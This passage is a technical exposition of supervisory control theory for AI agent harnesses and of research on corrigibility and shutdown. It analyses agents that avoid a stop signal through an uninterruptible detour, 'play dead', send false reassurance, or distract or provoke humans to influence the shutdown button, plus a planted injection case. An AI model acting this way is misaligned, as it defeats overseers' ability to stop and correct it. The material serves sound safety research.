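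For the shared record, the modeller would mark 0 and H and leave *stop* and *resume* out of $\Sigma_p$, because both depend on a human who may never act. The agent must then be able to reach a marked state from state 1 without being stopped, so the supervisor must not disable the detour. State H already meets the requirement because it is marked.

Excluding all uncontrollable events would be too strict, because a direct write cannot finish without the uncontrollable event *written*. An older condition, nonblocking under control, excludes uncontrollable events only in states where a controllable event is also possible. Ware and Malik give a small plant with two supervisors that each satisfy this condition but whose combination does not, so the plant has no most permissive solution. Progressive events avoid this problem because whether an event is progressive does not depend on the state.

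The same kind of problem can arise with several supervisors, since Goorden and colleagues point out that supervisors that are each nonblocking alone can block when they run together. Suppose the engineer has changed the record's software so that a stop during a write does no damage. One supervisor forbids *write* under a rule about direct access, and another forbids *detour* to keep the agent within reach. Either supervisor alone leaves the agent one way to work, but together they trap it in state 1. If H is marked and *stop* counts as progress, a test of the combined system will not detect this.

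The modeller must also decide whether the supervisor may refuse *resume*. *Fault Recovery in Discrete-Event Systems with Intermittent and Permanent Failures* (Koraginjala, 2009) makes a similar distinction for plants that return to normal after a failure. The supervisor can prevent the return if it takes a repair or a reset, but not if the fault clears by itself. A human's *resume* could be modelled either way, but making it controllable seems safe, since refusing to restart an agent never weakens a stop. A harness could then keep the agent halted until somebody has checked the record.

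A plant that returns to normal may not behave as it did before the failure. Koraginjala therefore looks for one supervisor that is nonblocking for an infinite family of plant models. The thesis shows that a bounded number of these models is enough to find the most permissive solution, and applies the method to two propulsion systems and a resource allocator.

### Restarting after faults and manual control

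Engineers of production systems have had to solve a practical version of this problem, because people often take over a machine during an interruption and leave it in a state that the automatic program was not designed to handle. *Robust Manual Control of a Manufacturing System using Supervisory Control Theory* (Bonafilia, Carlsson and colleagues, 2014) describes work on a laboratory cell at Chalmers University of Technology in which two industrial robots assemble a model car. The aim was to let an operator run the cell by hand while ensuring that automatic operation could always resume.

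The cell has almost 100 operations, and a single automaton for all of it would have tens of billions of states. The team modelled the operations compactly, marked the state in which the car is complete, and synthesised a supervisor. They extracted from it the condition under which each operation may start. The operator's screen offers only the operations whose conditions hold. An ordinary laptop evaluated 3,675 such conditions in about 35 milliseconds, and the screen updates once a second.

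These conditions prevent, for example, a deadlock involving the car's floor and roof. A robot may pick up the roof before the other robot has laid the floor, which saves time. But if both robots pick up roofs, neither is free to lay the floor, and the cell has no operation for putting a part back. The original program avoided this by deciding in advance which robot would do what, but that protection was lost when an operator chose operations one by one.

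This arrangement restricts the human, which an override must never do. It is compatible with an override if the stop remains uncontrollable and only the commands that follow it pass through the supervisor. Operators of the Chalmers cell can also bypass the screen and work directly through the underlying industrial controller, which prevents collisions but not deadlocks.

After an interruption, the supervisor may also be wrong about the plant's state. If the agent is allowed only one direct write and a network fault hides that write from the supervisor, the supervisor will still have no write on record and will permit another. Alves and Pena (2020), in *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata and Supervisory Control Theory*, address this with synchronizing words, which are strings that lead an automaton to the same state wherever it starts. Running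 such a string puts both the supervisor and the plant in a known state. One automaton with four states, for example, has a synchronizing word of nine events.

Most models of machines have no synchronizing word, so Alves and Pena add recovery events that create one. They also work out when the synthesized supervisor still has a synchronizing word, and how to restart only the part of a factory that a fault has affected. Andersson, Bergagård and their coauthors had earlier used restart states to bring the physical plant and its controller back into agreement after an unforeseen error.

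Recovery events have the same side effect as the reset in the board game. If they let the system return to its initial state from every state, then every state is coreachable as long as the initial state is, and the system is nonblocking whatever else the supervisor forbids. To check whether the work can finish without a recovery, an engineer has to exclude the recovery events from $\Sigma_p$.

### Reaching a safe state within a bound

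Nonblocking requires that a path to a marked state exist, but does not require the system to take it. Malik and Leduc note that the two conditions are equivalent under a strong fairness assumption, which is that any transition that can occur infinitely often does. This assumption may be reasonable for a machine that fails at random, but it is hard to justify for an agent that chooses its own actions and might make the same choice every time.

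Suppose the agent can also check its draft in M, through an event *check* that leaves it there. Since *deliver* is always possible, the system is nonblocking. But the agent might check its draft forever, and the stop signal could not reach it while it did.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, strengthen the condition to exclude this. For a state $x$, let $C(x)$ be the set of strings that lead from $x$ to a marked state for the first time. The system is quantitatively nonblocking with bound $N$ if it is nonblocking and

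$$|s| \le N \quad \text{for every reachable state } x \text{ and every } s \in C(x)$$

No loop through unmarked states can remain, because it would produce arbitrarily long strings. For example, a delivery vehicle must reach one of two service areas within three moves, but an ordinary nonblocking supervisor allows it to shuttle between two storage areas indefinitely. A supervisor that achieves exactly the behaviour $K$ within the bound exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and satisfies the bound. If any solution exists, there is a most permissive one.

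With states 0 and H marked and *write* forbidden, the original shared-record system has a bound of 2, because the longest route to a marked state is *detour, deliver* from state 1. Once *check* is possible, no bound holds unless the supervisor forbids *check* or limits how often it occurs.

Zhang and colleagues also define a version with a separate bound for each marked state. Giving H such a bound would be a mistake, because an agent that nobody stops can complete any number of tasks without halting. A bound on halting has to count events from the press. Suppose the plant has separate press and halt events, the supervisor forbids new actions after a press, and the agent halts only once any write in progress has finished. A press during a write is then followed by *written* and *halt*, so the bound is 2.

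In early research on the stabilisation of discrete-event systems, Ozveren and Willsky (*Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, 1989) call a system stable if every path passes through a chosen set of states infinitely often. This definition suits a working agent, which should keep returning to idle. An agent ordered to stop should instead reach a safe state and remain there.

Attraction covers this second case. A set of states $A$ attracts a state if every path from that state enters $A$ after finitely many events and then stays there. If the supervisor's decisions depend only on the current state, a path outside $A$ cannot visit the same state twice, because it could then repeat the loop forever. It must therefore enter $A$ after at most as many events as there are states outside $A$. Schmidt states in lecture notes that the computation needed to find all the states from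 which a supervisor can achieve this is proportional to the number of states times the number of events. In *On Optimal Attraction in Discrete-Event Processes*, Brave and Heymann (1990) compute supervisors that minimize the length or total weight of the route to $A$.

In the original shared-record plant, a supervisor can make H attract states 0, 1 and M by forbidding *begin*, *write* and *detour*. From M the agent delivers its result and returns to 0, where *stop* is the only event left. State 2 is outside the region of attraction because a stop there leads to X, so the supervisor cannot guarantee that an agent already writing will halt safely.

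All these bounds count events, so they do not limit how long the agent may wait between events. An agent in M could take an hour to deliver without breaking a bound of two events. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) represents time by a *tick* event and limits the number of ticks instead. In its version of the delivery example, a tick lasts two minutes, and the vehicle must be able to reach a service area within five ticks and its charger within nine. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor fails because it lets the vehicle wait in a storage area for any number of ticks. To meet the limit, the supervisor has to force the vehicle to leave before the next tick.

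## Maximal permissiveness: forbidding no more than necessary

Most requirements leave an engineer several supervisors to choose from. In the shared-record example, with states 0 (idle) and H (halted) marked, the supervisor that forbids only *write* keeps the record intact and is nonblocking. A supervisor that forbids all four controllable events also does both, but the agent then sits idle until somebody stops it. Both supervisors are controllable and nonblocking, so the theory adds a preference for the one that forbids less.

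One supervisor is at least as permissive as another if its supervised language contains the other's. A supervisor is maximally permissive if it meets the requirements and is at least as permissive as every other supervisor that meets them. Ramadge and Wonham call the resulting behaviour "minimally restrictive". It isn't obvious that such a supervisor exists, because two acceptable supervisors might each permit something the other forbids, and permitting both might be unacceptable.

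### Why a largest solution exists

In the changed record software, where a stop during a write does no damage, one supervisor could forbid *detour* and another could forbid *write*. Neither is more permissive than the other. They can be combined by allowing every string that at least one of them allows. The agent may then choose either way of working for its first task but must keep to it, because neither supervisor allows a string that mixes the two. This combined behaviour is still controllable and nonblocking, and the same holds for any two supervisors.

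To see why, let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be controllable languages. A history that their union allows is a history that at least one of them allows:

$$\overline{K_1 \cup K_2} = \overline{K_1} \cup \overline{K_2}$$

Suppose such a history $s$ belongs to $\overline{K_1}$. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event $\sigma$ after $s$, then $s\sigma$ is also in $\overline{K_1}$, because $K_1$ is controllable, and hence in the union. The same argument works for $K_2$. The union also preserves nonblocking, because if $s$ can be completed to a marked string under one of the supervisors, the union contains that string too.

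The same argument works for any number of languages, so we can take the union of all the controllable, nonblocking behaviours that a requirement $K$ allows. This union is itself controllable and nonblocking, and it is the largest such behaviour because it contains all the others. Ramadge and Wonham write the largest controllable part of $K$ as $K^\uparrow$. If it is empty, no supervisor can enforce the requirement. In the case of the record with the changed software, the union includes behaviours in which the agent alternates between direct writes and detours, so the largest behaviour allows every mixture of the two.

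An engineer can also use the largest behaviour to test whether a requirement still lets the agent do its job. Suppose the agent must be able to produce certain strings and must never leave the behaviour $K$. Ramadge and Wonham show that a suitable supervisor exists exactly when $K^\uparrow$ contains those strings. In the original plant, $K^\uparrow$ does not contain *begin, write, written*, so if the job requires direct writes, no supervisor can allow them and still keep the agent within $K$.

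Every acceptable supervisor is thus a restriction of the maximally permissive one, so a designer who later wants stricter rules can find every acceptable option by restricting it. The designer has to check nonblocking again after adding a rule, since the restriction may remove the last way to finish. The drawback of maximal permissiveness is that anything the engineer forgot to forbid stays permitted. In the example, this includes the detour, where the stop signal does not reach the agent.

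Not every version of the theory has a largest solution. Ramadge and Wonham mention that one may not exist when the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) explains that one also may not exist when the supervisor does not see every event, because the property that replaces full observation is not preserved under unions.

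### Removing states until nothing changes

The proof by unions shows that a largest behaviour exists but gives no practical way to find it, since there may be infinitely many behaviours to combine. The synthesis algorithm works in the other direction. It starts with everything the plant can do and removes states:

1. Combine the plant with any memory that the requirement needs, and remove the states that the requirement forbids.
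2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat until there are no more such states.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches a marked state.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the initial state has been removed, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor permits every uncontrollable event, and it permits a controllable event exactly when that event leads to a remaining state.

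For the shared record, with 0 and H marked, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Test | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement forbids the state | X | 0, 1, 2, M, H |
| An uncontrollable event leads to a removed state | 2, because *stop* leads to X | 0, 1, M, H |
| The same test again | none | 0, 1, M, H |
| No path leads to a marked state | none | 0, 1, M, H |

The algorithm keeps state 1 because the supervisor can forbid *write* and the detour still leads back to state 0. The algorithm therefore returns the supervisor that forbids only *write*.

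One pass was enough here, but a small change to the example shows why the algorithm has to go back. Suppose users send the agent its tasks, so that *begin* is uncontrollable, and a further requirement rules out the detour. Suppose also that an agent nobody has stopped must always be able to return to idle. The algorithm removes X and M, and then state 2 because of *stop*. From state 1 the agent can now only be stopped, so it cannot return to idle, and step 3 removes state 1. But *begin* leads from 0 to 1 and no supervisor can forbid it, so the algorithm removes 0 when it returns to step 2. Since 0 is the initial state, no supervisor exists. If the algorithm had stopped after one pass, its supervisor would have had to forbid *begin*, which is uncontrollable.

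Gu and Zhu prove in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* that the result is the largest possible. A set of states is good here if it contains no forbidden state, no uncontrollable event leads out of it, and each of its states can reach a marked state without leaving it. The algorithm never removes a state that belongs to a good set. While the whole set remains, the uncontrollable events from its states lead to remaining states and the paths to marked states are intact, so neither test can remove a first member. The states left at the end form a good set that contains every other good set, so it is the largest.

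### Running time

If the plant has $m$ states and the requirement's automaton has $n$, the combined automaton has at most $mn$ states. Every round except the last removes at least one state, and each round examines each transition a limited number of times. Ramadge and Wonham therefore give a running time of $O(m^2n^2)$ for a fixed set of events. Without the nonblocking requirement, a single backward search from the forbidden states along uncontrollable events is enough, and the running time is $O(mn)$. The shared record has six states and eight transitions, so a reader can do the whole computation by hand.

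This work happens before the agent runs. During the run, a harness like the one Gu and Zhu describe only has to look up which events the supervisor permits in the current state.

Finding the smallest automaton that carries out a given supervisor's decisions is harder. Ramadge and Wonham report that deciding whether $k$ states are enough is NP-complete, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. They don't regard this as a serious obstacle, because in many problems a supervisor with a clear structure is probably more useful than one with the fewest states.

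The serious obstacle is the size of $m$ when the plant has many components running side by side. For the earlier workcell of ten machines, with about ten million joint states, $m^2$ is about $10^{14}$. Gohari and Wonham (2000) showed in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* that, in general, a better algorithm is very unlikely to avoid building the combined automaton. The same difficulty arises when the requirement consists of many separate rules that must all hold.

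Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) classified the difficulty more exactly in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*. They proved that deciding whether a supervisor can make a plant of many components behave as specified is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these and are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

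Memory is the smaller problem because a program can compare the behaviour of two sets of automata without building the combined automaton for either set. It only has to track the current state of each component as it tries out events. But the number of state combinations it may have to try grows exponentially with the number of components. To show that a fast shortcut is unlikely, Rohloff and Lafortune adapted an older construction in which a set of small automata together simulates a computer with limited memory. A fast method for comparing the automata would also quickly predict what that computer does. They also considered computing each of the supervisor's decisions only when needed, which can save computation when the plant is a single automaton but doesn't remove the difficulty when there are many components.

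These results concern the worst case, and Gohari and Wonham took theirs as a reason to study plants with special structure. Ramadge and Wonham had already given the example of a set of independent machines, of which at most $k$ may be in certain states at once, such as drawing full power. The supervisor may affect the order in which different machines act, but must not restrict what any machine can do on its own. A program can decide whether such a supervisor exists, and compute the least restrictive one, in time polynomial in the number of machines and their states, because it can analyse each machine separately.

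Another approach is to compute a separate supervisor for each requirement. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* reports times for a plant of four components with four requirements. A single supervisor for the whole system took about 4,006 seconds to compute. The four separate supervisors took 0.01, 0.03, 2.66 and 2.72 seconds, and a check confirmed that together they permitted exactly the same behavior as the single supervisor.

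Separate supervisors don't always combine so well, since they can block one another, and checking for this is hard in general. According to *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017), no known polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether several nonblocking automata remain nonblocking when they run together. Goorden and colleagues therefore look for conditions that make the check unnecessary. They use a graph of how the plant's components and requirements depend on each other to identify the parts of a system that need no synthesis. The supervisors synthesized separately for the other parts are then together controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive for the whole system. Some industrial systems meet these conditions.

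### Goals that the agent must eventually reach

Reactive synthesis is a counterpart to supervisory control in computer science. It goes back to a problem the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, of constructing a circuit automatically from a description of how its outputs should depend on its inputs. The modern version starts from a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, and computes a program that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive from the environment. A human's stop would be such an input. The program normally runs forever and chooses its own outputs, whereas a classical supervisor only forbids events.

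A reactive-synthesis algorithm usually returns a program that satisfies the formula but is not guaranteed to be the most permissive. This is mainly because the formulas often express liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, and such requirements generally have no single most permissive solution.

The agent can keep checking its draft in state M, and we require it to eventually deliver every draft. We assume that an agent with only one permitted action left will take it. A supervisor then meets the requirement if it forbids further checks after a fixed number per draft, whether that number is one or a thousand. Any supervisor that works can be made more permissive by allowing one more check, and it will still work. But the union of all these supervisors permits checking forever, so the agent may never deliver.

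Ramadge and Wonham found the same obstacle when they extended their theory to infinite sequences of events. The union of finitely many controllable behaviours is still controllable, but the union of infinitely many may not be. A largest solution does exist if the requirement is closed, which means that an infinite sequence is acceptable whenever the plant can produce it and the requirement allows all of its finite beginnings. "At most ten checks per draft" is closed, because any sequence that breaks the rule breaks it at a specific point. "Eventually deliver" isn't closed, because delivery remains possible at every point in an endless series of checks, even though it never happens.

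Nonblocking avoids the problem by asking for less. In the notation of temporal logic, one can compare two requirements:

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\textit{marked} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{AF}\,\textit{marked}$$

Both formulas begin with $\mathsf{AG}$, "at every point of every possible run". The one on the left continues with $\mathsf{EF}$, "some continuation reaches", and is the nonblocking condition. The one on the right continues with $\mathsf{AF}$, "every continuation reaches", and is a liveness requirement. The nonblocking condition gives the engineer a unique most permissive supervisor, but the agent may put off finishing forever. Under the liveness requirement the agent has to finish, but a most permissive supervisor exists only once the engineer has decided how much delay is acceptable, as in quantitative nonblocking.

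### When a refused agent tries again

In the classical theory a forbidden event doesn't occur, and forbidding it has no drawback beyond the lost behaviour. When a harness refuses a language model's action, however, the model receives an error message and may propose something else, or the same thing again. Each proposal requires another run of the model, known as an inference call, which takes time and costs money. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how much a supervisor hinders an agent by the expected number of refusals or calls before the task ends. They call this measure intrusiveness, and they show that the maximally permissive supervisor can do badly on it.

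In their example, an agent can reach its goal in two ways. It can go there directly, or it can enter a room and leave by an exit that leads to the goal. In the room the agent can also propose an unsafe action, which every safe supervisor refuses. All the events are controllable. At the start the agent proposes to enter the room with probability $a$ and to go directly with probability $1-a$. In the room it proposes the unsafe action with probability $b$ and the exit with probability $1-b$.

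The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, since the room itself is safe, and refuses only the unsafe action. A stricter supervisor also refuses entry to the room. Both are safe and nonblocking. If every call costs 1, whether the harness admits the proposal or refuses it, the expected costs are:

$$J_{\text{permissive}} = 1 + \frac{a}{1-b}, \qquad J_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

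Under the permissive supervisor, the first call always succeeds. With probability $a$ the agent is then in the room, where it needs $1/(1-b)$ calls on average before it proposes the exit. Under the strict supervisor, the agent stays at the start until it proposes the direct way, which takes $1/(1-a)$ calls on average. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$, the expected number of calls is 51 under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the strict one. The expected number of refusals is 49.5 and 1, respectively.

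The strict supervisor needs fewer calls whenever $b$ is greater than $a$, and the ratio between the two call counts grows without bound as $b$ approaches 1. When $b$ is close to 1, the agent almost always proposes the unsafe action. Gu and Zhu suggest that this could happen if an attacker has planted a persistent instruction to propose that action in the text the model reads.

In practice a developer would probably limit the number of calls, and the difference would then show up as failed tasks. With a limit of 20 calls and the same probabilities, the agent runs out of calls in about 41 per cent of runs under the permissive supervisor and in about one run in a million under the strict one.

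This is consistent with the result about unions. In any state, the permissive supervisor refuses no more than any other safe, nonblocking supervisor, but it lets the agent into states where the agent will propose many things that the supervisor must refuse. A stricter supervisor can help only if the agent has another way to do its work. In the original shared-record plant, an agent that kept proposing *write* in state 1 would also use up many calls. Every task passes through state 1, so the supervisor could prevent this only by forbidding *begin*.

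Gu and Zhu give a rule for deciding which additional events to refuse. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come from state $x$, and suppose an event that the maximally permissive supervisor permits leads from $x$ to $x'$. The improved supervisor permits the event exactly when

$$c + J(x') \le 1 + J(x)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an admitted call, which is 1 if every call counts and 0 if only refusals do. The left side is the cost of letting the agent go ahead, and the right side is the cost of refusing and leaving it where it is. In the example, $J$ is 2 at the start and 100 in the room, so the supervisor refuses entry. If several supervisors share the lowest cost, the rule selects the most permissive one. A program can compute this supervisor in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the other inputs.

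The rule needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action in each state. A wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the rule only removes events from a supervisor that is already safe. However, it can increase the expected number of calls. Suppose the designer estimates $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$, but the true values are 0.99 and 0.01. The rule then selects the strict supervisor, which requires 100 expected calls, while the permissive one would require 2.

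The calculation also assumes that the harness does not give the agent a list of the actions it would permit. An agent with that list could avoid many refusals. Gu and Zhu point out that the list would also help an attacker, who would otherwise have to discover the permitted actions one refusal at a time.

A stronger assumption is that after a refusal, the agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities, which depend only on the current state. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real language model may adapt after a refusal, repeat the refused call every time or abandon the task. Safety doesn't depend on this assumption, but the figure of 51 calls does. If the agent never repeated a refused proposal, the permissive supervisor would need about 2 expected calls and the strict one 1.5. If it repeated a refused proposal forever, it would get stuck with probability 0.495 under the permissive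 supervisor and 0.5 under the strict one. The large gap between the supervisors appears only when the agent keeps returning to a refused action but eventually tries something else, so a designer would need to observe how a particular model responds to refusals before choosing the stricter supervisor.

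## Avoiding the override without disabling it

The maximally permissive supervisor for the original shared-record example forbids only *write*, so the agent can finish a task only by going through M, where the stop signal cannot reach it. The supervisor still meets every condition defined so far, because controllability restricts it only where the stop signal can occur in the plant.

The synthesis algorithm rules out *write* because a stop in state 2 would do damage, and it keeps *detour* because no stop can occur in M.

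*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes the same pattern in a game between a human and an AI system that tries to maximise the human's reward. With probability 0.1, the system's reward function contains a sign error. The human can shut the system down only in certain "button states". When Carey hard-codes the system to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an expected reward of 0.9, because the order stops the faulty system in time. Carey then adds a path around the button state. The hard-coded stop still works perfectly in every button state, but the faulty system takes the new path. In 5 per cent of games the human loses 50 as a result, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

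### Requiring that the stop can arrive

The missing requirement is override availability: the plant must offer the override in every state that the supervised system reaches before a stop. In symbols, every string $s$ in $L(f/G)$ that does not contain *stop* must satisfy

$$s\,\textit{stop} \in L(G)$$

Every supervisor permits *stop*, so the longer string then belongs to $L(f/G)$ as well.

In the framework of Ramadge and Wonham, a requirement is a set of allowed strings, and a supervisor may always allow fewer. Van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink (2014), in *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic*, point out that such a requirement cannot demand that a particular event be possible. Their own method accepts requirements in a logic where $\Box$ means "in every reachable state" and $\langle e \rangle$ means "event $e$ can occur and lead to a state where". Override availability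 becomes

$$\Box(\textit{stopped} \lor \langle \textit{stop} \rangle\, \textit{true})$$

where *stopped* labels the states that follow a stop. The synthesised system is still controllable and maximally permissive, and van Hulst and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

For the shared record, an ordinary list of forbidden states is enough. No supervisor can disable *stop*, so whether it can occur in a state depends only on the plant. The engineer can use the transition table to forbid every unstopped state that has no entry under *stop*. This would not work for a controllable event, because the supervisor might disable that event while enforcing another requirement.

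M is the only state on the list. Once the engineer forbids it, the supervisor must disable *detour* as well as *write*, and an agent that has begun a task can no longer finish it. As before, no supervisor exists under the strictest nonblocking condition.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the table. An entry under *stop* means the signal reaches the agent in that state, and somebody has to test this on the running system. The halted state needs a test too. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, represent shutdown as a set of states the agent cannot leave, and ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting also does so in a similar one. Suppose every policy (a rule for choosing actions) within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score reaches shutdown in fewer than $N$ steps on average. In a sufficiently similar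 setting, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best then does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state. For the shared record, a forgotten timer that restarts the agent would turn H into such a state.

### A write that can be interrupted

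To let the agent work where a stop can occur, the engineer has to change the plant. Suppose the record's software now logs each change, so that a stop during a write no longer corrupts the record immediately. Instead, the stop takes the agent from state 2 to a new state R (interrupted), with the write half finished. Two controllable events are possible in R. The event *undo* restores the old version and leads to H, while *push-on* continues the interrupted write, corrupts the record and leads to X.

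With 0 and H marked, the algorithm removes X, which the original requirement forbids, and M, which override availability forbids. No uncontrollable event then leads to a removed state, because *stop* now leads from state 2 to R. Every remaining state can reach a marked one, so the algorithm ends after one pass.

| State | Uncontrollable events lead to | Supervisor permits | Supervisor forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
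| 0 (idle) | H | *begin* | – |
| 1 (ready) | H | *write* | *detour* |
| 2 (writing) | 0 or R | – | – |
| R (interrupted) | – | *undo* | *push-on* |
| H (halted) | – | – | – |

The supervisor forbids only *detour* and *push-on*. The agent can complete any number of direct writes, and a human can stop it at any point. From every unstopped state, the agent can return to idle or reach state 2, where it does its work, so the supervisor passes the stricter nonblocking tests too.

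The repair would not be enough without the availability requirement. The algorithm would keep M and forbid only *push-on*, so the agent could still choose a detour that no human can interrupt instead of the interruptible write.

R counts as a stopped state, so override availability does not require a second stop there, but the agent still has to execute *undo*. Without forcible events, the supervisor can permit *undo* but cannot compel it, so the agent might stay in R. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a larger example, in which an agent is putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Abandoning control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first takes down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. During that time, the state corresponding to R would contain a lot of activity, and the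 engineer would have to decide how much of it is compatible with a stop.

### Whether the human presses

Override availability ensures that a press can reach the agent, but the agent may be able to influence whether the human presses. Suppose that in state 1 the agent can send a message, *reassure*, to tell the human that all is well, and that it remains in state 1 after sending it. The plant allows *stop* both before and after the message. If the message is false and the human never presses again because of it, the automaton does not change.

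The basic theory represents whether a press is possible, but not its probability or anybody's reasons. Some extensions add costs or probabilities, and *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* cites several. Formal research on shutting down AI systems, by contrast, starts from the agent's incentives. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. They study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for its utility function, the numerical score the agent maximises on average. A supervisor can enforce part of each condition.

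| The agent should | A supervisor can | A supervisor cannot |
|---|---|---|
| shut down when a human presses the button | forbid new actions after a press | make the agent halt, if it can only forbid events |
| not prevent the press | keep the agent within reach and away from the button's wiring | keep it from talking the human out of pressing |
| not cause the press | forbid the agent to press its own button | keep it from provoking the human |
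| create only agents that also obey the button | forbid the launch of an agent whose model lacks a stop | ensure that the new agent matches its model |
| otherwise pursue its normal goal | keep a way to finish open | make the agent pursue the goal well |

The difficulty with a utility function is that any value placed on shutdown can give the agent a reason to influence the button. Suppose that uninterrupted work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth $c$, and the human will press with probability 0.5. The agent can distract the human, which reduces the value of its work to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1. The expected values are

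$$\text{leave alone: } 5 + 0.5c, \qquad \text{distract: } 8.1 + 0.1c$$

so distracting the human pays if $c$ is below 7.75. If the agent can provoke the human at the same cost, and thereby raise the probability of a press to 0.9, this pays if $c$ is above 10.25. The agent leaves the human alone only when $c$ lies between these values. If influencing the human costs 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough $c$ always makes this kind of prevention worthwhile and that a high enough $c$ does the same for provocation. In the automaton all these cases look alike, because *stop* is possible whether its probability is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

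One proposed remedy is utility indifference, which gives the agent, when somebody presses the shutdown button, the utility it would have expected if nobody had. The agent then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that it will therefore not give up any utility, however little, to make the machines it builds respond to a shutdown. It may also arrange for its own button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected utility of 10, because the agent counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed.

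Carey tests a simple form of this remedy, which gives the agent the utility it would expect once it has reached the button state. The agent accepts the risk of shutdown if going around the button state would slightly lower its utility, but goes around if doing so would slightly raise it. A supervisor with override availability does better here because it forbids the path around the button, however much utility the path offers the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes progress on the utility function itself, presenting a method for modifying any goal to meet four of the five conditions, with an extension for the condition on newly created agents.

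### Why useful agents would care about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, assumes that the agent's choices follow a pattern of preferences, but not that it maximises expected utility. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability $g$. Trying to prevent the press lowers this probability to $f$, and trying to cause it raises the probability to $h$. Thornley proves that an agent satisfying six conditions reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome with one. The conditions include consistent preferences, planning at least one step ahead, and indifference to manipulating the button for its own sake.

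If $f$ is zero because the signal cannot arrive, requiring override availability rules out the attempt. If $f$ is 0.01, *stop* can still occur in the plant after any of the three actions, so the theory treats the actions as equivalent.

An agent with no preference about the press would avoid this result, but Thornley argues that it would probably not be very useful. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts over either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it can also rank any two outcomes consistently, each short life can tie with at most one long life. At most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life are then ties, so the agent prefers one length to the other in at least 30. If the agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now, then under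 Thornley's further assumptions it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown.

One could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that anybody could confirm the aversion was general enough, since an agent might mislead the human, make threats, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. A supervisor is similarly limited, because it can forbid only the forms of manipulation that the plant lists as separate events. For example, the plant may represent both an honest report and a misleading one as the event "message sent".

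Thorstad argues that these results need further assumptions to show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. Thornley's agent has not yet received a request to stop. A request would be evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and an agent that gave weight to harm would take the request into account. An agent that respected people's wishes would also not be indifferent to blocking a shutdown after a request, so it would violate one of the six conditions. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something off the street but drops it when told to.

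A supervisor can easily apply different rules before and after a request, since its decisions depend on the whole history. The engineer could add an event *request* and forbid *detour* only after it has occurred. In the shared-record plant this would be weaker than override availability, because someone might make a request when the agent was already in M, where the request would not reach it.

Thorstad also warns of a "safety tax", the performance lost to a safety measure. One method trains agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. In a small grid world, such an agent chooses at random between a life of two steps and one of five, even when the longer life would let it collect far more coins. Keeping the override available also reduces performance, by an amount that depends on the plant. With the original shared record, no task can be completed, whereas with the repaired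 record the only loss comes from the detour.

### What the human has to know

An agent can obey every request and still do harm if the human does not know when to make one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define a property of the agent and the human together, which they call shutdown instructability. Let $H=0$ mean that the human requests a shutdown, and $S=0$ that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, with zero as the neutral level. The property has three parts:

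- Obedience means that $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The notation "do" means that a request is imposed on the model, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never actually make.
- Vigilance means that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, shutting down has a higher expected utility than continuing. The agent has to behave in such a way that this is certain.
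- Caution means that $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, so that shutting the agent down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

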